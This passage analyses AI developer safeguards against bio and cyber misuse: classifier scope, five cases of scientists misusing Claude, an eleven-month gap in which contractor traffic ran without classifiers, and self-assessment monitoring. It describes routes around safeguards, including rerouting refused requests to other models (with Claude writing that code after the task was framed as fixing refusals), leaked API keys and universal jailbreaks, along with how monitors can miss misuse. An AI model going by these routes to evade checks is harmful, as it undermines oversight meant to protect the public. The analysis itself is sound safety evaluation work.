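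The 2021 case would also be harder for reviewers in practice. Anthropic can stipulate that no other tool could find Log4Shell, but a reviewer at the time would have had to run other tools to check this, and wouldn't have known what attackers had privately.

### Coverage gaps and other objections

The scale has no clear place for a harmful request that a developer left outside the scope of its safeguards. If Fable 5 gave dangerous help when asked in an ordinary way, the finding would score highly on ease of weaponization and probably on discoverability, because an attacker would need no special technique. But the draft defines jailbreaks as unusual ways of prompting that bypass safeguards, and an ordinary request of this kind doesn't bypass any. Anthropic also asks for potential cyber jailbreaks in its new reporting programme, so a researcher who found a coverage gap might not think to submit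 it.

Techzine thought the proposed factors made sense to measure but doubted that the framework would spread, because OpenAI was not among the named partners and Chinese developers had little reason to follow an American standard. It also worried that letting Anthropic lay the groundwork could lock other companies into Anthropic's rules. The lack of Chinese participation matters less in a dispute between an American developer and its own government, but the concern about Anthropic's influence still applies, because the company would help write the standard officials used to judge its models.

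Moussouris warned in July that every US developer was now under pressure to adopt overly sensitive safeguards to avoid being singled out for export controls. A severity scale could reduce that pressure if the government agreed not to restrict models over low-scoring findings. Kessler's testimony suggested a more discretionary approach. He told the committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's distribution if they didn't follow the voluntary process in the president's June executive order.

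## Biology safeguards for novices and for trained scientists

The dispute over Fable 5's cyber classifiers concerned a request that any programmer might make. Biologists make similarly ordinary requests, and whether a safeguard should block them depends on whom the developer wants to stop. A classifier meant to stop beginners can allow most of what a professional virologist asks a model to do, but the same requests are hard to allow if the developer is worried about a weapons programme that employs professional virologists.

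Anthropic designed its 2025 classifiers to guard against misuse by novices. By the time it released Fable 5 in June 2026, it was also concerned about misuse by trained scientists.

### CB-1 and CB-2

Anthropic uses two capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons.

- **CB-1** concerns known weapons. A model crosses it if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background to make or obtain such a weapon and use it.
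- **CB-2** concerns novel weapons. A model crosses it if a well-resourced team could use it in place of the very specialised expertise needed to design and deploy one.

Anthropic already treats several Claude models as capable of giving the help that CB-1 describes. In September 2026 it concluded, based largely on the judgement of a few experts, that Mythos 5.1 had not reached CB-2. It restricted dual-use biology research anyway, with the same expanded safeguards it had used for Mythos 5, according to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026), a guide by the life-sciences consultancy IntuitionLabs. Anthropic took the same kind of precaution with Opus 4 in 2025, one threshold lower.

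The two thresholds call for very different scopes.

| | Novice, known weapon | Skilled team, novel weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Help the attacker needs | Practical instructions for standard laboratory work, and advice when it fails | Choosing experiments, analysing data, designing molecules |
| What the developer can compare requests with | Known agents and known steps | No complete list |
| Legitimate users who ask for the same help | Mainly specialists in dangerous pathogens | Much of academic biology and the drug industry |

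A novice has to ask about the dangerous parts because they don't know how to do them. A trained team already knows how to do most of the laboratory work, and can get useful help from a model without mentioning a weapon. The team might ask which of several experiments to run next, or why a set of measurements looks odd. These are among the most common questions scientists ask models.

Suppose users send 100,000 requests for help with designing molecules, and ten of them come from a weapons programme but look just like the others. A classifier that recognises the topic perfectly still has to block all 100,000 or none. By the rule in the section on hacking requests, blocking is worthwhile if answering one harmful request does more than 9,999 times as much harm as blocking one legitimate request. That could be true for a weapon capable of starting a pandemic, but it would be absurd to assume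 it for most other kinds of misuse.

Asking users about their purpose wouldn't solve this, because some would lie and others might not know what their work is for. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on malicious uses of Claude, gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet Union's biological weapons organisation. It employed thousands of researchers, and most of them thought they were doing basic or defensive science because nobody had told them the programme's purpose. A Biopreparat scientist could have misled a chatbot while sincerely describing their work.

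### Five cases of concern

The same report describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for work that could help develop biological weapons. Anthropic believes that no private company had published evidence of this kind before. None of the five cases involved Fable or a Mythos-class model.

Anthropic doesn't claim that any of the scientists intended harm. It withheld their names, institutions and countries, partly because it was unsure of their aims, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. The title of Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research* therefore overstates Anthropic's claim. In the article, Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, says that nobody announces such a plan like a comic-book villain. Business Standard's *Anthropic quietly sets up biology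 lab* reports some scepticism about the findings, which is understandable because outsiders have only Anthropic's summaries.

| Work | Who used Claude | Model | How Anthropic found it | What the classifier did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grant application on enhancing chikungunya virus | A platform serving dozens of life scientists, many of them virologists | Unnamed | A classifier block led to an investigation | Blocked the application; related writing later got help |
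| Experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals | One researcher outside the US | Sonnet 4, then Haiku 4.5 | No method given | Didn't prevent weeks of help on these weaker, less guarded models |
| Grant application on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox | A customer of a reseller with more than a dozen clients | Opus 5 | Logins led to proxies shared with a banned account farm | Allowed it |
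| Collection and redesign of venom molecules | A researcher in a state-supported programme | Unnamed | No method given; banned for evading regional limits | Largely allowed it, by design |
| Redesign of toxins | A researcher in a national programme | Unnamed | No method given; banned for violating regional limits | Largely allowed it, by design |

The chikungunya application was within the classifier's scope, and the classifier blocked every exchange connected with it. The proposed work aimed to make the virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. Even so, Anthropic investigated because the applicants appeared to be civilians but planned to do the research at a military institute. It found a platform that sent its traffic through US servers to get around Anthropic's regional restrictions. When Claude was likely to refuse a request, the platform sent it to a competitor's model.

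Sending a blocked request to another model gets around Anthropic's safeguards, but it isn't a jailbreak, because Claude never answered the request. How much the block achieved depends on how good the other model was. Anthropic banned the operator's accounts, but the operator was back within days. Claude then wrote much of the code for diverting biology questions to more permissive models, because the operator had described the job as a fix for excessive refusals.

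Claude also gave editorial help with later material from the chikungunya project, which described the changes to the virus mostly as losses of function. This could be a robustness failure, if the classifier would have blocked the same material described more frankly, or a coverage failure, if the classifier allows editing of research papers however their authors describe the work. Anthropic could find out which by submitting the material with each description, but it doesn't report having done so.

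The bird flu researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, planning experiments, interpreting data and writing up results. The plan involved a pathogen with enhanced pandemic potential. Anthropic says that its classifiers robustly block this kind of research, and that they therefore confined the researcher to its weakest class of models. That may be right, but Anthropic doesn't mention any blocked attempts on a stronger model, and people also choose small models because they are cheap.

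Nobody seems to have evaded a classifier here, and Anthropic clearly regards the topic as dangerous. The researcher got help because Anthropic had put lighter safeguards on models it considered too weak to matter. Whether that was a mistake depends on how much those models contributed. Anthropic calls the help "primarily clerical assistance", but it included study design, which isn't clerical work. A weak model may design studies badly, though, which would support Anthropic's view that the uplift was limited.

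Opus 5 drafted the entire orthopoxvirus application in about an hour, including the central hypothesis, experimental design and statistical plan. The classifier didn't intervene because the application's stated aim, weakening the virus by removing a gene, was outside its scope. Anthropic points out that knowing what the gene does is just as useful to someone who wants to preserve or strengthen its effect. An expert could reasonably want this application blocked or consider it ordinary virology, and better jailbreak resistance wouldn't help in either case.

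**The venom and toxin projects** had mostly therapeutic aims, such as new painkillers, but the same methods could produce compounds that paralyse people. Anthropic says the work went largely unimpeded "by design", because the classifier was meant to keep novices from developing known biological weapons with potentially catastrophic impact. Neither researcher was a novice, and both were working on new molecules. The toxin researcher told Claude to describe a toxin and some viral proteins vaguely in progress reports. That hid information from their readers, but there's no indication that it was needed to get past the classifier.

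Anthropic directed the safeguards on its 2025 models, such as Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5, mostly at novices recreating known weapons. It says it did so because evaluations had shown that these models were well short of being able to meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research. It no longer gives the same assurance about its current models.

This is a reasonable defence of the safeguards on Sonnet 4. It is weaker for Opus 5, a 2026 model that could write a research proposal for a trained virologist. Anthropic's explanation for that model has to be that the work was too close to beneficial research to block.

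None of the five accounts describes a clear jailbreak, but this is weak evidence that jailbreaks are rare. Anthropic picked these cases as notable examples. The only one it traces to a classifier alert began with a successful block, and a jailbreak that worked the first time would have produced no alert.

It's also unclear what made the venom and toxin work misuse. Anthropic banned those researchers for using Claude from places where it isn't offered. The same requests from a university in a supported country would presumably have gone through, and might never have attracted attention. Anthropic was concerned partly because of who funded the work, which a classifier can't detect from a question about a molecule. Knowing the funder is also an imprecise way to identify misuse. When Anthropic examined 30 days of activity associated with institutions of adversarial states, it found roughly 35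 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

### Blocking almost all biology on Fable 5

Fable 5 posed a different problem because Anthropic thought it could help even experts. The company says the model outperforms experts on some very complex biological tasks, and that its tests showed Fable 5 could significantly help a malicious actor. A classifier aimed at novices would have left much of that help available.

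Anthropic didn't yet have a classifier that could separate dangerous expert work from the rest, so at launch it blocked almost everything to do with biology. A classifier this broad is much easier to build because it only has to recognise the subject, and the developer doesn't need a list of the ways someone might design a weapon that doesn't exist yet. In effect, the wide scope made up for an incomplete threat model. Anthropic says the alternative was to delay the model's general release by weeks or months.

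Constantin (2026), in *'Access versus catastrophe'*, reports that Fable 5's blocking became a running joke among users, with one complaining that it still wouldn't explain how babies are made. Other users' sessions stopped mid-task. The blocking also fit poorly with Anthropic's marketing. *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* (pharmaphorum) describes a launch that emphasised drug discovery, followed by a backlash from AI researchers when they learned that Fable 5 would redirect biological and chemical questions.

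The redirected questions went to Opus 4.8 at first, as HLTH (2026) reported, and later to Opus 5. A more capable substitute makes a block less disruptive for a legitimate user but gives an attacker more help. Opus 5 drafted the orthopoxvirus application in an hour, so a skilled virologist blocked by Fable 5's classifier still gets a capable assistant, subject to Opus 5's own safeguards. Anthropic says Opus 5 can't help a malicious user as much as Fable 5 can. Its August post gives no figure for the difference, although the value of every biology block depends on it.

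### The August revision

Anthropic announced the rewritten and retrained biology classifier on 7 August 2026. The company had spent several weeks on the classifier's new rules, which describe benign uses in much more detail. Experts inside and outside the company had commented on the rules.

Users can now expect far fewer interruptions when they ask about symptoms, lab results or textbook biology, and healthcare professionals can get more help with clinical tasks. Fable 5 still hands over requests that Anthropic considers dual-use, including requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design. Anthropic says this makes the model unusable for professional biology research and drug development.

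Biology-related switches to the weaker model fell by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. According to IntuitionLabs, switches of all kinds fell by roughly 67% in the Claude.ai chat service, 55% in Cowork (Anthropic's tool for office tasks), 17% in Claude Code and 7% on the platform for developers.

If the 85% cut applied equally to each product and nothing else changed, biology had previously caused about 79% of all switches in the chat service (0.67 ÷ 0.85) but only about 8% on the developer platform. These assumptions are rough, but the pattern suggests that the old classifier mostly interrupted members of the public asking everyday questions, and that they gained most from the change. A researcher who designs proteins could have had every request blocked both before and after the change.

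Anthropic says the revision reduced the safety margin around harmful and dual-use content without moving the classifier's boundary into that content. A large fall in blocks is consistent with this account, but it would also happen if the classifier had become worse at detecting dangerous content.

### How to check for lost coverage

A developer can look for lost coverage by running the old and new classifiers on the same stored conversations and collecting every request that the old one blocks but the new one allows. Biologists who didn't write the new rules can then check a random sample of these requests for harmful ones.

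Suppose reviewers read 1,000 of these requests and find nothing harmful. The usual 95% upper limit is then about three divided by the sample size, so the true share of harmful requests is probably below 0.3%. If the revision releases a million requests a month, up to 3,000 of them could still be harmful. Reviewers would do better to read more of the requests that come close to a restricted topic and fewer routine ones, such as questions about sore throats.

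Ordinary traffic may also contain no examples of the misuse that matters most, since very few people are trying to build a novel weapon, so experts have to write some harmful and dual-use requests themselves. For CB-1, they can work from known routes to known weapons. For CB-2, they have to include requests that look like normal science, and they'll sometimes disagree about which of those a safeguard should block. The developer should record that disagreement, because a recall figure means little if half the experts would have chosen different requests to block.

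An item-by-item comparison of the two classifiers can reveal gaps that a comparison of overall recall would miss. Suppose the test contains 500 harmful requests, of which the old classifier blocks 495 and the new one blocks 490. Recall has fallen only from 99% to 98%, but the new classifier may miss ten requests that the old one blocked, while blocking the five that the old one missed. If all ten are questions about poisons that sound as if a hospital doctor wrote them, the revision has opened a gap that people could exploit.

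Anthropic wanted Fable 5 to answer more clinical questions while continuing to block toxicology, but doctors who treat poisoning need answers to both kinds of question. The developer should also test harmful requests disguised as medical or classroom questions. The old classifier blocked most medical questions, so such a disguise was of little use. Reducing the margin of harmless questions that a classifier blocks can therefore make it less robust, even if it still catches every undisguised harmful request.

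Finally, the developer can compare Fable 5's and Opus 5's answers to the newly allowed requests. If the two models' answers are equally useful to an attacker, wrongly allowing a few requests does little additional harm. If Fable 5's answers are much more useful on some topic, that topic needs closer review.

Anthropic published very little of this kind. It says it "verified the new classifier would still generally trigger" for harmful content and dual-use research, and "generally" allows for some misses. It doesn't give a recall figure for either classifier or the number of test questions, or say whether anyone outside the company checked the result. Anthropic may well have run all of the tests above, and it has good reasons to keep the questions secret, but it could publish the scores without the questions.

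The one outside figure comes from IntuitionLabs, which reports that Anthropic's safeguards refused 94.2% of the hazardous prompts in SecureBio's BioTIER-refuse benchmark. IntuitionLabs doesn't connect the figure to a particular model or classifier version, so we can't tell from it whether coverage changed in August. Scores on the same benchmark from before and after August would be much more informative.

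### The case for blocking broadly

The argument for keeping safeguards broad is strongest where a mistake could be catastrophic and a developer can't tell good requests from bad ones. Both conditions seem to hold for expert biology. Anthropic cites the US intelligence agencies' 2026 threat assessment, which says that several states probably maintain active offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. People in such programmes know how to make dangerous tasks look like normal research, and they have more opportunities to get those tasks allowed when a developer relies more on fine distinctions.

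Broad blocking is also reversible. Anthropic relaxed its classifier two months after launch, and users who had lost access in the meantime could use other models. If Fable 5 had helped someone solve a hard problem in weapon design, Anthropic couldn't have taken the answer back. This supports starting with broad restrictions and narrowing them later, as Anthropic did. It doesn't show how long the restrictions on virology, toxicology and molecular design should last, and delay in lifting them also does harm if it slows the development of medicines.

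### What biologists lose

The restrictions cover some of the model's most valuable uses for biologists. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 designed proteins that bound their targets ten times more strongly than the best entries in competitions run by the company Adaptyv Bio, but IntuitionLabs found no independent laboratory that had repeated the comparison. If the result holds up, drug developers would want this ability. Fable 5.1 has the same underlying model but doesn't offer it to them, because the restrictions cover molecular design.

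Switching between models also causes practical problems. In Anthropic's apps, a switched conversation stays with the weaker model until the user changes it back. The classifier can also react to text the user didn't type, such as a connected file or a search result. A scientist who runs the same analysis on several datasets might get some results from Fable 5.1 and others from Opus 5. Anthropic labels each answer with the model that wrote it, so a careful user can keep track, but IntuitionLabs advises research groups to log every switch and repeat important analyses.

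Biologists can also cite the chikungunya case against the restriction. The platform's developer responded to Claude's refusals by sending sensitive questions elsewhere. A law-abiding vaccine researcher could do the same, but their employer might have approved only one supplier, and they wouldn't use stolen or fraudulent accounts. The restriction may inconvenience honest users more than the people Anthropic is worried about.

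As with hacking requests, the block achieves little if other models can do the same work. If Anthropic is right that no other model offers the help Fable 5 does, the block has a real effect, but the vaccine researcher also can't get that help elsewhere.

### Verified access

Anthropic concludes from the venom and toxin cases that a classifier can't both permit beneficial expert work and prevent harmful expert work. It says the only safe way to offer frontier biology capabilities is through trusted user programmes. A developer can then block a broad range of requests from the general public and a narrower range from scientists whose identity and workplace it has checked. OpenAI had followed the same reasoning when it planned its trusted access programme for biology in 2025.

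Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program (LSVP) gives life-science professionals access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with safeguards that are more permissive for biology. Anthropic says it developed its biology access programme in partnership with the US government. According to IntuitionLabs, the LSVP was still an invitation-only trial for advanced researchers in early September 2026. Approved users still face some checks, since Mythos 5.1 runs classifiers for the same categories of harm as Fable 5.

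As long as entry is by invitation, the programme helps only biologists Anthropic already knows about. A small company or a researcher at a little-known university may have an equally good reason to use the model but no way to apply. Opening enrolment would solve much of this problem, but would also mean judging more applicants whose claims are hard to check.

In the September cases, the reseller in the orthopoxvirus case and the bird flu researcher both depended on Anthropic not knowing who they were. Verification would have hindered the reseller, which operated from an account with a randomly generated email address and served more than a dozen unrelated customers. It would also have excluded the researcher, who used a privacy email service and an automatically generated username.

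Several of the people involved had real scientific jobs. Anthropic describes the bird flu researcher's institutional context as credible, and the researchers who wrote the chikungunya application appeared to be civilians. If they had been in a country that Anthropic serves, they might well have passed an employment check. To find the problem, Anthropic would have needed to know that the chikungunya work was going to take place at a military institute, or to notice it in their requests once they had access.

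Verification also can't reveal a purpose that the applicant doesn't know. Most of Biopreparat's scientists could have truthfully described themselves as researchers doing basic or defensive work. Anthropic therefore wants to combine trusted access with classifiers for the highest-risk content, and to retain enough data to identify misuse, including by people it has already approved.

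## Conversations on which the classifiers did not run

Verified access lets some people use a model with fewer classifiers, or none, after the developer has checked who they are. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that about 50,000 people it hadn't checked had also been using its models without the biological weapons classifiers, because of a mistake that went uncorrected for eleven months.

This was a failure of traffic coverage, the share of conversations on which a safeguard runs. Nobody had to disguise a request, and the classifiers' scope and accuracy made no difference, because the classifiers were switched off in these conversations.

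### How the gap arose

AI developers pay contractors to talk to their models and judge the answers, and use those judgements in training. Anthropic's contractors work for outside vendors and reach the models through what the company calls human feedback platforms. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) summarizes the main facts from Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report. Between May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed models with these classifiers, and April 2026, the contractors generated around 133 million exchanges, and the classifiers blocked none of them.

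The cause was a flag meant only for internal use, which turned off blocking on all traffic from these platforms. Anthropic presumably needs such a flag so that its staff can test how a model behaves without safeguards. The flag also turned off alert logging, so nobody at Anthropic saw a list of the conversations that the classifiers would have blocked.

Most of the contractors could hold open-ended conversations with the models, not just rate a fixed set of answers. The vendors were responsible for vetting the contractors, and many vendors' checks couldn't have stopped even a CB-1 attacker, a novice with a basic technical background. Anthropic thinks that before April 2026 such a person could probably have got a job with one of the vendors, for example as a red-teamer.

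The models' refusal training may still have applied, but it would have been a weak obstacle. Anthropic says in its February 2026 Risk Report that widely known universal jailbreaks get around refusals in most AI models that lack classifiers like its own. A malicious contractor could have tried one of these existing jailbreaks, whereas the four people who beat Anthropic's public challenge each needed at least 33 hours.

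Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the gap after publishing the February report. Neither outlet explains how. A smaller incident on the same platforms may have led to the discovery, though this is a guess. In April 2026 an outsider told Anthropic that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to get an API key, a credential that lets software use a model directly. The contractors had used it to reach models outside their assigned work, including, for about two weeks, Mythos Preview with no blocking classifiers for biology. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it. Investigating the key would have given Anthropic a reason to examine how the platforms were set up.

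### What Anthropic found in the conversations

Anthropic still had the transcripts, so it could look for misuse afterwards. It had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message people had sent in those eleven months for harmful biological content. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk.

| Who produced the transcripts | Flagged | Read by staff, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams, on the same infrastructure | 757 | None mentioned |
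| Contractors doing deliberate red-teaming | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
| Everyone else | 62 | All 62 |

The staff found no clearly concerning misuse, though a few conversations were potentially dual-use. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short.

That conclusion is probably right. Few people want to build such a weapon, and a contractor would have had to notice that the classifiers were off. But the review was least thorough where a malicious contractor was most likely to be. Anthropic names red-teaming as a job that would have given an attacker access, and a red-teamer's questions about pathogens would have raised little suspicion. Even if all 30 of the sampled red-teaming transcripts were harmless, as many as 34 of the 378 could still have been worrying (the 95% upper limit). Reading the other 348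 would have taken little work compared with screening 133 million exchanges.

Sonnet 5 also checked what people asked, apparently without the answers, so it might have missed an innocent-sounding question that got a dangerous answer.

Although the conversations were short, the novice in Anthropic's threat model could collect dozens of answers across many of them. On average, each contractor had about 2,660 exchanges over the period, or roughly 240 a month. Most of these were presumably assigned work, so the average doesn't suggest that anyone collected answers this way. To rule it out, Anthropic would have to group the transcripts by person and read each person's biology questions together. The press accounts don't mention such a step.

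### How Anthropic rated the risk

In a February report, Anthropic rated the catastrophic risk from known chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". It now says the report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", and it has retroactively raised the February rating to low. Its current rating, according to Clubic, is "low but not negligible".

Anthropic raised the rating, even though the gap very probably did no harm, because finding one such gap makes it more likely that there are others it doesn't know about. This reasoning is sound, because the transcripts are evidence about what the contractors did but can't show whether some other group of users is also missing from Anthropic's list.

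In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) says he thinks Anthropic is worried about exactly the right thing. He is also troubled by how long such mistakes last and how many people they reach. If someone claimed to have bypassed the classifiers, he thinks there is a good chance they would have found a route where the classifiers weren't running rather than a jailbreak.

In the February report, Anthropic treats a failure in which the output classifiers go down and the model answers harmful questions as similar to having a universal jailbreak available, though worse. It had expected public universal jailbreaks to be available on at most 10% to 20% of days, whereas the classifiers were off on the contractor platforms every day for eleven months. This comparison overstates the danger, since anyone can use a public jailbreak and only contractors could use these platforms. But in February,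 Anthropic cited the absence of known public jailbreaks as evidence that its safeguards were working, at a time when 50,000 people wouldn't have needed one to get past the classifiers.

All of this is Anthropic's own assessment. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, can demand an outside review of the Risk Reports but hasn't done so. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published by the evaluation organisation METR, covers a different section and relies only on Anthropic's text.

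### Exemptions that Anthropic granted on purpose

Anthropic never intended the classifiers to run on every conversation. Its February report lists users who are exempt because they have a legitimate need. The table lists these users alongside the contractors.

| Group | Size | What takes the classifier's place |
|---|---|---|
| A major life sciences company | Up to 10,000 exemptions | Anthropic vets the company by hand, reviews its security and monitors use |
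| Other exempt customers | A few hundred users in total | The same kind of vetting |
| US government users on classified networks | No fixed limit | Secret or Top Secret clearance, and isolated networks that the government accredits |
| Contractors (by mistake) | About 50,000 | Vendors' hiring checks, many of them weak |

The mistake therefore put about five times as many people outside the classifiers as all of Anthropic's commercial exemptions combined.

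A classifier checks each request with little information about who sent it. Vetting instead assesses the person once, and their later requests are mostly trusted. Relying on vetting is reasonable for the life sciences company, because its scientists need detailed answers about pathogens and aren't the novices whom the classifiers were meant to stop. The risk is that somebody gets access by posing as a trusted customer or stealing a real customer's key. Anthropic considers that unlikely but not implausible, and it pays outside firms to look for leaked keys on black markets.

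The risk of theft grows with the number of exempt accounts. Suppose each account has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being stolen in a given year. The chance of losing at least one that year is about 3% with 300 accounts and about 63% with 10,000. Very few thieves would want an account to help make a weapon, so the danger is far smaller than either figure. In November 2025 Anthropic stopped exempting large organisations as a whole. It still reviews security for the organisation, but gives exempt access only to employees who demonstrably need it. It also began to assess whether an applicant's activities, or its plans for Claude, could substantially increase the overall risk of harm.

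Government users could be the largest group, since Anthropic is willing to serve as many authorised people as it has capacity for and notes that millions hold the relevant clearances. The government vets users before and after granting access. A stolen password is less useful here than a stolen API key because the thief would need to reach an isolated network from an approved location. The main remaining danger is that a cleared person misuses their access.

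Exemptions can be partial. The later Life Sciences Verification Program, for example, leaves some checks in place for approved biologists. No classifier checks remained for the contractors, and Anthropic had not decided that they should be exempt.

### Why tests of the classifiers missed the gap

With traffic coverage, *u*, added to the earlier formula, the share of harmful requests that gets through is 1 − *ucr*. A block rate on test questions estimates *c*, the share blocked when people ask plainly, and a red-team exercise mostly estimates *r*, the share of those still blocked under attack. Both tests send requests to a classifier that is switched on, so *u* is 1. On the contractor platforms *u* was 0, so the classifiers could not have blocked any harmful requests there, whatever the values of *c* and *r*.

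Participants in Anthropic's bounty, for example, attack a separate test version of the model, so they would learn nothing about the contractors' version even if they searched for another thousand hours.

A red team with a broader scope might have found the gap. The safety case by Clymer and colleagues lets red-teamers use anything that a novice attacker could use, which arguably includes a job with a data-labelling vendor. A tester who got such a job and asked a question that the classifiers normally block would have got past them on the first day.

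Anthropic had checks meant for this problem. In February it said that it periodically listed its deployed models across products and confirmed that the safeguards still applied. It also sent identical test prompts through Amazon's cloud, Google's cloud and its own service to check that all three blocked the same content. This is a good way to find a classifier that has stopped working, but the checks can only cover routes that somebody has listed, and Anthropic hadn't thought of the contractor platforms as a place where misuse could happen.

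### Checks that would have found it

A more reliable inventory starts from the computers that run the model, because they produce every answer, whichever product the user has open. The developer can count the answers sent along each route and compare that count with the number of classifier results on record. Any difference should match the approved exemptions. The figures below are invented, except for 12 million, which is about the contractors' monthly average.

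| Route | Answers in a month | With a classifier result | Approved exemptions | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat app | 500 million | 500 million | 0 | 0 |
| Developer platform | 300 million | 297 million | 3 million | 0 |
| Contractor platform | 12 million | 0 | 0 | 12 million |

In this example, the classifiers ran on 98.5% of the conversations where they should have run, even though one platform had no protection. Attackers don't pick a route at random, so the developer needs a separate figure for each route.

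The comparison works only if the system records a result for every exchange, including the harmless ones. A log that contains only alerts is empty both when nobody has asked anything harmful and when the classifier is off. Even so, an empty log should have looked strange with this much traffic. Anthropic's published refusal rates for ordinary traffic range from 0.036% to 0.073%, depending on the classifier version. If the contractors' traffic had been similar, the classifiers would have blocked between 48,000 and 97,000 of the 133 million exchanges, mostly false positives. A chart of blocks by platform would have shown zero instead of the expected thousands a month.

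Test prompts are still useful as a second check if they are sent from an ordinary account on each route. A developer's test account might carry a different flag from a contractor's, so its prompts might be blocked when the contractor's would not be.

The developer can also make the system refuse to send any answer without either a classifier result or a valid exemption. A wrong setting then produces error messages, and users complain within hours, but the service also stops whenever the classifier does. Giving each exemption a named owner and an expiry date would help too, since someone would have had to renew the contractors' flag and justify it.

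Anthropic fixed the fault, according to a news report on Webull, but it's less clear what it changed to prevent similar faults. In late August 2026, after incidents in its cybersecurity evaluations, the company described related work in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. It had extended after-the-fact monitoring to most internal use of its frontier models as agents, and it was building controls to keep employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards. Those controls address the same kind of mistake, in which a setting removes protection without anyone deciding that it should, but Anthropic describes them for its own employees, not for contractors.

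## Finding misuse that the classifiers were not built for

Anthropic could investigate the contractor gap afterwards because it had kept the transcripts and could have a general model read them. A developer can do the same with ordinary traffic, where the classifiers are running but detect only the harms in their scope. Anthropic assigns each of its classifiers specific types of harm, so misuse that none of them covers triggers no alert.

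Developers sometimes learn about this kind of misuse from signs other than classifier alerts. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic traced only one of the five biology cases to an alert. Staff can also read conversations at random, but misuse is rare. If one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, someone who reads 1,000 has less than a 10% chance of seeing a harmful one.

The developer therefore needs an automated system that can read most of the traffic and isn't limited to a fixed list of harms. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's version, in which Claude assesses its own conversations.

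### How self-assessment works

After each of Claude's answers, the system adds a short instruction asking the model to reflect on the safety of the conversation. Claude's reply states:

- whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, such as one that may violate Anthropic's usage policy
- what kind of harm it involves
- how high a priority it should have for human review
- whether Claude refused
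- in one sentence, what led to the assessment.

This takes little computing power because the model has just processed the conversation and still holds the intermediate results in memory. It only has to read the instruction and write a few tokens, whereas a separate model would have to read the whole conversation. According to Prothom Alo's *অনৈতিক আচরণ শনাক্ত হলে গোপনে কথোপকথন পর্যালোচনা করবে ক্লড*, a Bengali news article based on one in India Today, each assessment takes about ten extra tokens and adds less than 2% to computing costs. Ten tokens are too few for a one-sentence explanation, so Claude presumably writes one only when it flags something. Anthropic's probe and classifier for dangerous weapons add a similar amount (about 1%), but self-assessment covers far more kinds of harm.

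Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* reports that the flagging system has run since June 2026, covers a large portion of Claude's traffic, and is available on every Claude model since Fable 5. Users don't see its assessments. Anthropic may keep and investigate a flagged conversation, but the flag doesn't block anything.

It may seem odd to ask a model that has just helped someone whether it should have. But Mariaccia and colleagues found that models often answer requests they classify as harmful, so asking separately can produce a different verdict. The developer can then compare that verdict with what the real-time classifiers did:

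| | A classifier blocked the conversation | No classifier blocked it |
|---|---|---|
| **Self-assessment flags it** | Probably harm that the developer already covers | A possible gap in scope, a missed plain request, a jailbreak or a false alarm |
| **Self-assessment doesn't flag it** | A false positive by the classifier, or a miss by self-assessment | Probably harmless, but includes any harm that both miss |

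A developer would look for coverage gaps in the top right cell, starting with conversations in which Claude didn't refuse. The bottom right cell contains nearly all the traffic but nothing that shows where to look.

### What the 78% figure measures

On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-positive rate of 1%. The stronger classifier is a language model that follows written instructions. Business Today describes it as more resource-intensive, which would explain why Anthropic doesn't run it on every conversation.

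The 78% is the rate at which self-assessment agrees with another classifier. Prothom Alo instead reports it as the share of harmful conversations that self-assessment detected, which can be very different.

Suppose 1,000 conversations are harmful, and the stronger classifier flags 800 of them and nothing else. If self-assessment flags 624 of those 800, the published figure would be 78%, regardless of how many of the other 200 it catches. Its true recall would be 62.4% if it catches none of those 200 and 82.4% if it catches them all.

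If the two methods made their mistakes independently, self-assessment would catch 156 of those 200 and both would miss only 44. But independence is unlikely, because both methods use language models, presumably versions of Claude, that probably apply similar criteria for harm. Both may mistake the same harmful conversation for routine chemistry. In the worst case, both miss all 200, and these misses don't lower the agreement rate because neither method flags them.

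Disagreements between self-assessment and the stronger classifier are also hard to interpret. If Anthropic counted false positives against that same classifier, some of the 1% could be real misuse that only self-assessment detected. The evaluation would count these flags as errors, even though they would be the most valuable ones. The stronger classifier may also flag some harmless conversations, and the evaluation would then count a miss when self-assessment correctly leaves them unflagged.

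The 94% figure is reassuring about the cases that matter most, as long as the priorities are right. If a model fails to detect how dangerous a conversation is, it will probably also give that conversation a low priority, and the conversation won't count towards the 94%.

Only experts in the field can check any of this. Ryan writes in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that Anthropic recommends that developers validate AI graders against human experts and report statistical uncertainty. To check self-assessment, the experts would have to read the conversations on which the two methods disagree and some that neither method flagged.

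### How many harmless conversations go to review

Almost all conversations are harmless, so even a false-positive rate of 1% means that many are wrongly flagged. The table assumes a million conversations and, for simplicity, treats 78% as the true recall. The rates of misuse are invented.

| Share of conversations that are harmful | Harmful ones flagged | Harmless ones flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
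|---|---|---|---|
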